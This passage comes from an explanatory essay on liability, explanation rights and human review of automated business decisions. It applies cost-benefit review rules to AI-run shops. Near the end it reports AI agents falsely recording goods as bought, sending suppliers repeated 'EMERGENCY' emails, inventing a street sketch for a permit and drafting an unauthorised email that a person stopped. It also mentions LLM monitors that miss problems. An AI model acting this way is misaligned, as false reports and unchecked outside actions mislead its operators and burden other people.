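Contract law is stricter, because a company generally has to keep its side of a deal no matter how careful it was. Nearly every American state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for electronic business. Under Minnesota's version, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did. The term covers simple ordering scripts as well as modern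 AI agents. If the sandwich shop's agent orders 500 sandwiches instead of 50 from a supplier's sales program, the owner can't escape the contract merely because she never saw the order.

Under the commentary to the 1999 act, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Its drafters also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

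The owner might still escape the contract for another reason. Contract law often releases a buyer if the seller knew, or must have known, that the order was a mistake. When both sides use software, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the program's owner sued. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. They found that he hadn't set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so the exchange had no right to cancel.

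The American act gives some extra protection to individuals. If a person types 500 instead of 50 into a company's ordering program, and the program offers no chance to correct the error, the person can cancel the order by acting promptly and returning the goods. The act does not give this right to a company whose own program makes the error.

### How the company and its supplier divide the loss

A company that has compensated a customer may try to recover the money from its software supplier. How much it recovers depends mostly on their contract. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude some losses, such as lost profits.

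Suppose the retailer pays €24,000 a year for the refund software, and the supplier's liability is capped at that amount. If a software fault causes €180,000 in mistaken refunds, the supplier pays at most €24,000 and the retailer bears at least €156,000.

The cap also affects how hard each side tries to prevent the fault. Suppose the fault has a 5% chance of happening each year, and the supplier could prevent it with €5,000 of extra testing. The expected loss is 5% of €180,000, or €9,000, so the testing is worth its cost. But the supplier's share of that loss is only 5% of €24,000, or €1,200, so it has little financial reason to test unless it fears for its reputation. The retailer can offer to pay for the tests or ask for a higher cap. It can also limit all refunds to €10,000 an hour, which would bring the loss from a 45-minute fault below the supplier's cap. A large retailer can negotiate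 such terms, but the sandwich shop's owner probably has to accept the supplier's standard contract.

### What the EU's new product liability law changes

A contract between a company and its supplier doesn't bind an injured stranger. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. It replaces a 1985 law and treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

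The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that the EU has corrected the date, which some official texts gave as "after 9 December". Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. With less than four months to go, Lanphear and colleagues counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself.

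For most automated business decisions, though, the directive changes little, because it covers only certain kinds of harm to people:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work
- loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

It excludes pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy when they occur on their own. Knight Capital's trading losses would therefore fall outside it, as would PocketOS's deleted database, which held business data. A shopper overcharged because of a pricing error has no claim under it either. But if a factory's scheduling policy sends a robot into a visitor, the visitor could claim from the makers of the robot and the software.

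A company can become a manufacturer without selling anything, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A factory owner that writes its own scheduling policy could therefore be liable as the policy's manufacturer. The same applies to a company that substantially modifies another company's product and puts it into service. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training a bought AI system on the company's own data could count as a substantial modification.

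The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. The injured visitor must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is hard when the evidence is inside a neural network. Once the visitor has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the visitor shows that it is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their draft laws, which could make claims easier to prove there. Germany also lets courts order evidence from third parties, such as a software supplier that is not being sued.

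If the robot's software was the defective part, the visitor can claim the full amount from either the robot maker or the software maker. If the robot maker pays, it can then try to recover the money from the software maker. It can give up that right in advance only if the software maker is a small business. No contract between the two makers can reduce what the visitor receives.

### Who must explain a decision

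A customer who gets a refund may not care how the software works. Someone whom software has refused a loan or dismissed from a job has more reason to ask. Four sets of rules give such people some right to an explanation or to a human decision:

| Rules | Decisions covered | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Where the law allows such a decision at all, usually let the person reach a human and contest it; explain the logic involved | In force since 25 May 2018 |
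| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through platforms such as courier apps | Have a human decide on any suspension or dismissal; give written reasons | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Decisions about work, lending, housing, education and healthcare that software makes without real human involvement | Give notice, explain on request, and offer an opt-out or, in many cases, an appeal to a human | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
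| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Includes hiring, managing and dismissing staff, and assessing credit | Appoint trained overseers with the authority to override or stop the system | From 2 December 2027 |

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies when a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and significantly affects that person. The company may then go ahead only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

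In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made it harder for a company to use the second condition as a way out by having an employee press the final button. The case concerned a woman whose loan application a lender had refused after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret and said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a problem with this arrangement, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't explain a score it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated.

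The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The ruling matters beyond credit because a system that only advises can still count as making the decision. Guidance from EU data-protection regulators takes a similar approach to human review within a single company. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token review isn't enough.

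In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. The case was against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, whose assessment had led a mobile operator to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The court held that a company must describe, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

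The European Commission has proposed a revision to Article 22 that, according to the digital-rights group EDRi (2026), would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to remove this change. The member states have since agreed their negotiating position on the wider package, but talks can start only after the European Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article still applies for now.

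The AI Act's duties for employment and credit were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. A private company that is already using a high-risk system when the duties start doesn't have to meet them unless the system's design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore install dismissal software in November 2027 and use it for years without appointing the overseers that the act requires.

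The Platform Work Directive is the strictest of the four on dismissals because it requires a human to make the decision. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. These rights apply to self-employed couriers as well as employees, but not to someone who works in an ordinary shop.

A company can avoid California's privacy rules on automated decisions by having a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Separate regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring and management software, whether or not a person reviews the result.

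### Decisions that need no explanation

Most operational decisions in business fall outside all four sets of rules. When Alibaba's policy orders 50 units of a product, the decision isn't about a person. A Zalando discount for a whole country isn't about any one customer either, and a factory schedule might only move jobs between machines.

Small changes can bring a decision under these rules. Software that plans lorry routes is high-risk under the AI Act if it assigns jobs based on each driver's past behaviour, but not if it treats all drivers alike. A shop's fraud filter probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when it refuses a single €50 order, but closing the account of a trader who earns a living on the platform could. Personalised prices normally fall outside Article 22 too, but regulators say in their guidance that a price can be so high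 that it effectively bars someone from a service.

A decision that falls outside these rules is still subject to other laws. Contracts bind the company, and competition law applies if its prices result from an agreement with competitors.

### Can everyone be innocent?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally blame people for an outcome, he reasoned, only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. With a conventional program, the programmer wrote the rule, so the programmer or the company can answer for it. A learning program develops its own rule from experience, sometimes after its makers have finished with it. Its makers can't predict everything it will do, its operator can't control each action, and we can't sensibly blame the machine itself.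 If all of this is true, nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.

One reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A manager who can't predict a system's individual mistakes may still know roughly how many it will make. The retailer that tested its fraud filter found that it was refusing about 600 honest customers a day. Nobody at the company chose which customers to refuse, but managers who have seen that figure and leave the filter unchanged are responsible for accepting those mistakes. If managers know they can't predict a system at all, they have a reason to limit it or test it further.

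This reply works less well when the company has been careful. A company might test a system for months, limit what it may do and monitor the results, yet the system could still cause harm in a way no expert had thought possible. Matthias's conditions then seem to clear everyone. But this may not be a new problem, because people have always suffered accidents that were nobody's fault. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines.

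Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish the lack of someone to blame from the lack of someone who can explain. Even when no one can be blamed for a decision, a company can make it easier to explain, for example by recording what the system did and naming an employee who must answer questions about it.

The EU's product liability directive contains a legal version of the same dispute. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence leaves the injured person to bear the loss in roughly the cases that worried Matthias. Finland excludes the defence, so a manufacturer there is liable even for defects nobody could have found. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn after it goes on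 sale when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the software can't escape liability just because the defect appeared after the sale.

### Blaming the nearest person

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned instead that blame can fall on a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

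One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators concluded that the valve was shut and reduced the flow of cooling water. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argued that accounts of both accidents concentrated on human error and paid too little attention to the systems that had misled the operators or left the pilots unprepared.

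Critics can object that the people in these cases did make mistakes, and that other crews might have saved the aircraft. Elish didn't claim that operators are always innocent, but her idea needs a test to separate scapegoats from people who failed at a job they could have done. Her evidence is also a handful of well-known accidents, which can't show how often operators are made scapegoats. An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues gives her idea some support. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), people read about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made errors. They blamed the human more than the machine.

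Air Canada, in its defence, shifted blame in the opposite direction, from the company to the software. Either way, the shift draws attention away from the managers who bought the system, set its limits and decided how many people would oversee it.

### An AI manager recommends a dismissal

Suppose an AI manager reads the attendance records of 40 shops and recommends dismissing an assistant who is recorded as missing six shifts. A human resources officer signs the dismissal letter. (People also carried out the dismissal at Andon Market.) The assistant had worked all six shifts, but the clock-in terminal was broken.

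If the dismissal is unlawful, the employer pays, whether or not the officer was careless. The dismissed assistant probably can't use the product liability directive against the software's maker, because lost wages without an injury are pure economic loss, which the directive doesn't cover. The employer could claim against the maker under their contract, up to any liability cap, but the maker will reply that its software read the records correctly.

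Whether the assistant can demand an explanation under Article 22 depends on what the officer did. If the officer signs almost every letter the system recommends, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the recommendation was the real decision. If the officer investigates each case and often disagrees with the system, the decision wasn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply, though ordinary employment law may still require reasons. In any EU country that has put the Platform Work Directive into law, a courier dismissed by a delivery platform would have a right to written reasons in either case.

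Blame depends on the same details. If the officer gets three recommendations a month, can see the fault reports from the shops and is free to reject any recommendation, an officer who signs without looking deserves a good part of the blame. But if the officer gets 60 a day, that leaves eight minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If the officer also sees only a score and a recommendation, and has to write a page of justification to reject one, the officer is a moral crumple zone. The signature makes it look as though a person decided, but the officer had no realistic way of finding out about the terminal.

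Matthias's two conditions, knowledge and control, are a good test for Elish's problem if we apply them to everyone involved. The shop's own manager knew that the terminal was broken. Whoever installed the AI manager could have connected it to the fault reports, and whoever set the officer's workload could have allowed more time. Each of them had more control over the outcome than the overworked officer, so several people share the blame and there is no responsibility gap.

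A real gap in responsibility would require a stranger example. Suppose the system has learned that assistants who often swap shifts tend to leave, and has started counting swaps as absences. Nobody programmed this rule or noticed it. Even so, the employer knew that learned rules can be wrong and that a wrong one could lead to someone losing their job. It could have required the officer to tell each employee the reason and hear their answer before sending the letter. The assistant knew which shifts she had worked, so a short conversation would probably have exposed either error.

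## Which decisions should be handed over, and under what limits?

A retailer that spent five minutes checking each of 10,000 daily stock orders would need about 100 full-time staff for that alone, so companies have to choose which decisions people should check. Some checks matter a great deal to the person affected, as when a few minutes' conversation could save a shop assistant's job. A good starting point is to compare the cost of checking a decision with the loss that the check prevents. This comparison leaves out some serious risks, which need separate tests.

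### When a check pays for itself

Reviewing every decision of a certain kind is worthwhile if

c × e × L > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong overrides

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the average loss from an error.

Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each review costs €1. This example leaves out delay and wrong overrides. If an error costs €50, a review saves 0.6 × 0.01 × €50 = €0.30 on average, so the company loses €0.70 per review. If an error costs €5,000, the average saving rises to €30, far more than the review costs. Reviews break even when an error costs about €167.

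A reviewer can cancel even the €30 gain by changing correct decisions. If each such change also costs €5,000, making one in only 0.6% of cases costs the company about €30 per decision. Delay can cancel the gain too, for instance if a supplier's offer expires while the order waits for approval.

The company can also check just some of the €50 decisions. Suppose the software can pick out a suspicious 5% of them that contains half of all the errors. In that group 10% of decisions are wrong, so a review saves €3 and pays for itself.

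### What the calculation leaves out

An error rate of 1% can mean that one order in 100 is wrong every day, or that every order is wrong on one day in 100. At 10,000 orders a day and €50 per error, scattered errors cost €5,000 a day. A fault shared by all the orders costs nothing on 99 days and €500,000 on the hundredth. The average cost is the same, but the best response is different. To catch a shared fault, a reviewer could check five orders each morning before the rest go out. If the reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing the fault in each order, the chance of missing it in all five is about 1%. The five checks cost €5 and save nearly €5,000 a day on average, although a reviewer who doesn't understand the fault may miss it in all five orders.

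Companies can also share faults. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, warn that organisations with similar data and software could all rush to the same suppliers or transport in a crisis. No company would notice this by checking its own orders, because each order would look sensible by itself.

Average costs also hide the risk of rare disasters. A one-in-100-million chance of losing €50 million adds only €0.50 to the expected cost of a decision, so a review that catches 60% of such errors saves €0.30, the same as in the €50 example. But a company that makes a million decisions a year has roughly a 10% chance of suffering that loss within ten years, and it may not survive. Reviewers are a poor defence against an error they will probably never see, so it's better to make the loss impossible, for example by capping order sizes.

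A company may also count only its own losses. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that Mona, the AI agent running Andon Labs' café, takes up the time of people who never agreed to take part. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel a mistaken order, and it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Suppose 10% of orders are wrong, and each mistake costs the café €5 and the supplier €45. A review that costs €1 per order and catches 60% of the mistakes would prevent an average of only €0.30 in losses per order for the café, but €3 for the two businesses together. Willison wants a person to check any outgoing action that affects other people. That may be too strict for routine orders, but the company should include the supplier's €45 when it decides whether a review is worthwhile.

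Finally, the error rate may come from a simulator, which can underestimate it. If an error costs €1,000, reviews catch 60% of errors and the simulated error rate is 0.1%, each review appears to save an average of €0.60, and the company will drop it. If the real rate is 1%, each review would have saved €6.

Live decisions are better evidence, but a company may need many of them. If it thoroughly checks n decisions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. In the €50 example, review costs more than it saves if the error rate is below 3.3%, and 90 error-free decisions are enough to show that. In the €5,000 example, the threshold is 0.033%, so the company needs 9,000 error-free decisions. Both figures assume that errors are independent and conditions stay the same.

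### Four further tests

These gaps suggest four more things to check before a system acts without approval: whether the company can undo the action, how soon it will see the results, how much it could lose in the meantime, and whether the people affected can object.

If a retailer can cancel a mistaken order for €5, each error costs €5 instead of €50, as long as someone notices in time. A company can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it, as the hosting company Railway did with deletions.

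The longer results take to arrive, the more mistakes a faulty system can make before anyone notices, so total exposure matters more than the loss from a single error. Suppose a fault affecting all 10,000 daily orders would take three days to show up. At a loss of €50 per order, the exposure is 3 × 10,000 × €50 = €1.5 million. If the company can afford to lose only €100,000, it should start by letting the system place about 667 orders a day, or find a way to notice faults sooner.

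When people can object to a decision, they protect themselves and help the company find errors. A customer charged twice will usually complain. But complaints reveal only mistakes that hurt the person who notices them, and customers who receive a refund they weren't owed will probably keep quiet. People also can't object to a decision they don't know about, as when software rejects a job application without telling the applicant why.

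### Letting software refer cases to a person

Software can also pick out the suspicious 5%. Researchers call this learning to defer, or training a system to decide some cases itself and pass the others to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces one branch of the field to 2016 work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who trained a program to make predictions and, at the same time, to decide when to hand a case over. Madras and colleagues later took the human expert's decisions into account.

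The principle is the same as in the review rule, except that the software estimates the benefit for each case. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) formalizes the principle that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the expert's fee. Suppose two refund claims are for €200 each and a review costs €4. On the first claim, the software has an 8% chance of being wrong and a clerk has a 3% chance. Referring it saves an expected 5% of €200, or €10, so the clerk should decide. On the second, the chances are 2% and 1.5%, so referring it would save only €1 and the software should decide.

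With several experts, the system adds each one's fee to the expected loss and picks the lowest total. If a contract clause has an expected loss of €100 when handled by software, €80 by a clerk who costs €4, and €20 by a lawyer who costs €50, it should go to the lawyer, whose total of €70 is the lowest. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends this to extra information for the expert, such as a credit report. A report can turn a poor choice of expert into the best one, if the improvement is worth the report's price.

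Training such a system can be expensive because the usual method has every expert answer every training case. With three experts at €4 per answer, 10,000 cases would cost €120,000. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo and Mohri (2025) ask only some of the experts about each case and report much lower training costs with no loss of accuracy.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system whose experts can handle only so many cases, so the downside of referring a case depends on how many are already waiting. If one reviewer has 20 claims in the queue and each takes three minutes, the next one waits an hour. A claim that would be worth referring when the queue is short may not be worth that delay.

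The same paper also deals with the problem that the system gets feedback only on the cases it refers to a person. If it never refers a whole class of claims, its errors on them could go undetected. As with any reviewed system, checking a random sample of the cases it keeps would help to supply the missing feedback.

### Raising and lowering an AI's authority

Learning to defer gives each decision to either the software or a person. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a mixture:

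action = weight × AI's recommendation + (1 − weight) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a method that the company has already tested, such as a base stock rule. If the rule orders 120 units, the AI recommends 200 and the weight is 0.25, the company orders 140. The weight rises as evidence for the AI gets better, and falls when the situation is uncertain, changing fast or dangerous. Dixon combines these three conditions in one measure of risk:

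risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how unsure the company is about its situation, from 0 to 1. D measures how far its beliefs have moved since the last decision, and C is the expected loss. Suppose a retailer has for some time put the chance that demand has collapsed at 10%, and a collapse would cost it €1,000. Then H is 0.47, D is 0, C is €100 and the risk measure is 47. If the chance jumps to 40% overnight, H is 0.97, D is 0.31, C is €400 and the measure is about 509. As the measure rises, the system applies a larger penalty to the AI's authority, which shifts the decision towards the reference rule. A cautious company can increase this penalty. The AI's stated confidence has no effect by itself, which is sensible because models often report high confidence when they are wrong.

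If the retailer became certain that demand had collapsed, however, H would be 0, and the formula would give 0 no matter how large the loss. Dixon treats this formula as one option among several, and a company would want one without this flaw.

The stress tests used synthetic data. Dixon simulated financial markets and AI systems of varying quality, and ran each combination 500 times. The table shows average yearly growth of the investment:

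| Simulated AI | Reference method alone | AI alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The mixture avoids most of the damage from an AI that fails, but gives up much of the gain from a good one. In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, Dixon's method scored best for three of four kinds of AI. The comparison partly favoured the method, because the score penalised giving the AI authority in risky conditions, which the method is designed to avoid. When the AI was always poor, a simpler rule that kept close to the reference did slightly better.

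Dixon also replayed real market history using stored AI recommendations, which he had altered to make them more or less reliable. The mixture earned a better return for its risk than the AI alone when the recommendations were least reliable (a Sharpe ratio of 0.99 against 0.83), but a much worse one when they were most reliable (0.39 against 1.56). In another test, the AI's average weight rose from 26% to 76% as its evidence improved, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The method shifts authority as intended, but that doesn't mean a company would earn more by using it, and nobody has yet tested it on stock orders or prices.

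Many decisions can't be mixed. A company can order 140 units instead of 120 or 200, but it must either keep an employee or dismiss them, and sign with one supplier or another. For such decisions, it can instead give the AI more authority by raising its spending limit or widening the range of cases it handles. It should give a new version of the model the same authority only after that version has performed well, since newer models sometimes do worse, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the vending-machine test.

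### Should people stay involved at all?

Andon Labs doubts that human review can keep automated businesses safe. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, includes the claim that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The company predicted in its launch post for Andon Market, its San Francisco shop, that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop", as blooloop's *Andon Market* reports. The founders believe AI-run businesses are coming anyway. They told Observer, for *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that they hope to start a wider discussion of what AI can do before it takes over more jobs.

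AI agents can produce more text than people can review. By August 2025 Andon Labs had only seven vending machines, yet its staff could no longer read everything the agents wrote, so they used other language models to monitor the agents for problems. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, also makes human review less reliable.

But the same report includes a case where human review worked. After a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend, an agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licensing its algorithms, and a person stopped it from being sent. People could sometimes compensate for the limits of the monitoring models, which saw only short stretches of conversation and often couldn't tell whether what an agent said was true.

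Those agents are old now. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the vending-machine agent. He also said that agents do best in simple operations. The article describes an agent that struggled when about 25 Fortune journalists sent it dozens of requests at once for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded things as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before, though the goods arrived just in time.

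The more complicated businesses are doing worse. Andon Market's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Rent of $7,500 a month would explain nearly all of the drop if it came out of the same account. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the takings. A new café with a human manager might also lose money, so these results are better evidence of the current state of the experiments than of what AI can eventually do.

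Andon Labs also hasn't removed people entirely. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the company employs the shop's staff itself and says that people step in if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Somebody has to look at a decision to know that it is illegal, so people still oversee the AI, focusing on the decisions that could do the most harm.

Gieger and Metzger favour autonomy within limits, with companies defining in advance when an agent may act alone, when it needs approval and when it must escalate a case. In their approach, people check the agent's proposals at first and give it more freedom as its record of validated decisions grows. This is close to the review rule and the four tests, but they don't say how long the record must be, and for rare decisions with large losses it may never be long enough.

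A third view is that supply chains lack the data for full autonomy. TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn't run your supply chain* argues that a sudden rise in stock may reflect a promotion that most of the company hasn't heard about, and that a manager may tolerate a late supplier because of a delicate negotiation. An agent without this information could cancel the stock or drop the supplier. The article recommends using agents as advisers until companies have better sensors and fuller information, and predicts that contained environments will automate sooner.

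This argument is too strict if it requires complete information, because human planners don't have that either. A more useful test compares the data the software has with what the reviewer knows about a particular decision. No buyer has private knowledge to add about most of Alibaba's million combinations of product and warehouse. But someone knows about the secret promotion, and the easiest remedy may be to enter it in the system.

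Each of these positions suits its holder's business. Andon Labs recruits staff to build organisations "without humans in the loop", and in September 2026 it announced it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells software for running supply chains. The TechRadar author is a director at Wiliot, which sells sensors for tracking goods.

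### Applying the tests to five decisions

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | When does it see the results? | Can those affected object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | Often, until the goods leave | Within days | The supplier can query a strange order |
| Daily discount | Only for future sales | Sales the next day, full profit at the end of the season | Customers can decline to buy |
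| New supplier contract | Only as the contract allows | After weeks or months | The supplier can negotiate before signing |
| Factory layout | Hardly | After construction | Workers can, if someone asks them in time |
| Dismissal | Partly | Perhaps never, unless the employee objects | Only if they learn the reason |

A routine reorder resembles the €50 example, so the software can send it without approval. It still needs a range for each order, a limit on total spending and a few checks every morning, and it should reorder only products that the business already uses. At the Stockholm café, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that need fresh ones. A spending limit might have let both orders through because they were cheap, but a rule that sends first-time purchases to a person would have caught them.

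Suppose a mistake in a daily discount loses €5 on each of 20 pairs of shoes, or €100 in total. At the error and catch rates given earlier, a review that costs €1 would prevent an average loss of only €0.60, so people should not check every price. But a fault that affects 10,000 articles would cost €1 million. The software therefore needs limits on how far a price can move in a day and on the average discount for each brand. People should choose the software's objective and keep some articles on the old pricing method until the end of the season to check the effect on long-term profit.

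A new supplier contract is different because the company signs few of them. Suppose a bad contract costs €20,000, and a €100 review catches half of the bad ones. The review saves money if the agent makes a mistake in more than 1% of contracts. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 error-free contracts, or 30 years for a company that signs ten a year. An agent can look for suppliers, collect quotes and draft the terms, but a person should sign, especially as a contract can bind the company even if nobody read it.

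The case for review is even stronger for a factory layout. If a bad layout costs €1 million and a €20,000 independent check catches half of the bad ones, the check saves money on average whenever the chance of a bad layout is above 4%. The real chance is unknown, because the evidence comes from a simulator. In Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's main tests, about 12% of attempts to build a simulator produced one that ran normally but gave wrong answers. Not every such error would spoil a layout, but the figure is high enough to justify building a second simulator from a separately written description and walking through the plan with the people who will work there. AI can search for designs, but a person should approve the layout before the company builds it.

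A mistaken dismissal mainly harms the employee. Suppose 2% of recommended dismissals are mistaken, each mistake costs the employer €2,000 and the employee €15,000, and a €50 conversation with the employee would expose 80% of the mistakes. Each conversation would save the employer an average of €32, which is less than it costs, so an employer that counts only its own losses might skip it. The average saving rises to €272 when the employee's losses are included.

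Human review is also weak when the reviewers prompted the recommendation themselves, as happened when Andon Market dismissed an employee in August 2026. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but the AI manager, Luna, had lost track of its own attendance policy. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that staff at Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this, so when the staff reviewed the recommendation, they were checking an answer to their own question.

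A simple counter could have flagged the third late shift and prompted a conversation months earlier. Software can do this well, and it can collect the attendance records. A manager who didn't ask for the recommendation should then hear the employee's side and decide. If only 0.1% of the system's recommendations were mistaken, a conversation costing €50 would save less than €14 on average, but someone about to lose their job should still have the chance to answer.
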